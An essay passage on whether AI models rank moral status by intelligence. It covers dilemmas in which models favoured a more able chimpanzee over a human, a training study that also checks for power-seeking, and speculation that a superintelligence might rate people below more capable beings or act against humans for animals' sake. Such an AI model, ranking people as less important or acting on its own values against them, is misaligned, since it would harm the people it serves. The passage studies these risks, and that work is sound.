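The closest evidence comes from another part of Jotautaitė and colleagues' study. They told seven models that a human and a chimpanzee were dying of the same disease and that there was only enough medicine for one. Every model was neutral when the two had equal mental abilities, but when the chimpanzee had greater abilities, five favoured the chimpanzee and two stayed neutral. People given the same dilemmas favoured the human every time. Most of the models also preferred the more able of two humans, much more strongly than people did.

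The models may only have been responding to the one detail that the question emphasised. Jotautaitė and colleagues say they don't know whether a plainly irrelevant detail would have had the same effect. The dilemmas were also already published, so they may have been in the models' training data. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models follow the rule, and weaker evidence that they would act on it.

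When the choice was between saving people and saving dogs or pigs from sinking boats, the models nearly always saved one human, even if it meant losing 100 animals. This may reflect loyalty to humans, but a model that cared about intelligence and assumed that people have more of it would make the same choice. The result is less comforting because such a model might choose differently if the other boat were full of superintelligent machines.

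Whether a superintelligence would treat humans as just another animal depends largely on whether it sees moral status as something gained by passing a threshold of ability or as something that keeps rising with ability. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that full moral status should rest on the ability to act on principles that others could accept and to pursue one's own idea of a good life, and not on sentience, the capacity to feel. Most humans pass that test, and everyone who passes has equal status, so a machine wouldn't be entitled to a higher status for being far more intelligent. If status kept rising with ability instead, each increase in the machine's abilities would make people relatively less important. The models' preference for the more able human looks more like this kind of scale. Even a threshold would protect people only if the machine didn't set it above their abilities.

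Some people might welcome a machine that used the scale. According to a New York Times account quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, the Google co-founder Larry Page said that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win, and he called Elon Musk a "specieist" for objecting. The same question could come up among machines. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, much of which involves experiments on other models.

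Developers could instead teach a model to care about creatures less intelligent than itself. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trains models to be compassionate towards animals, and also tests whether they are compassionate towards humans and whether they seek power. These further tests matter because concern for animals wouldn't automatically protect people. Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, and a machine that gave real weight to those animals' lives would have to decide how to respond.
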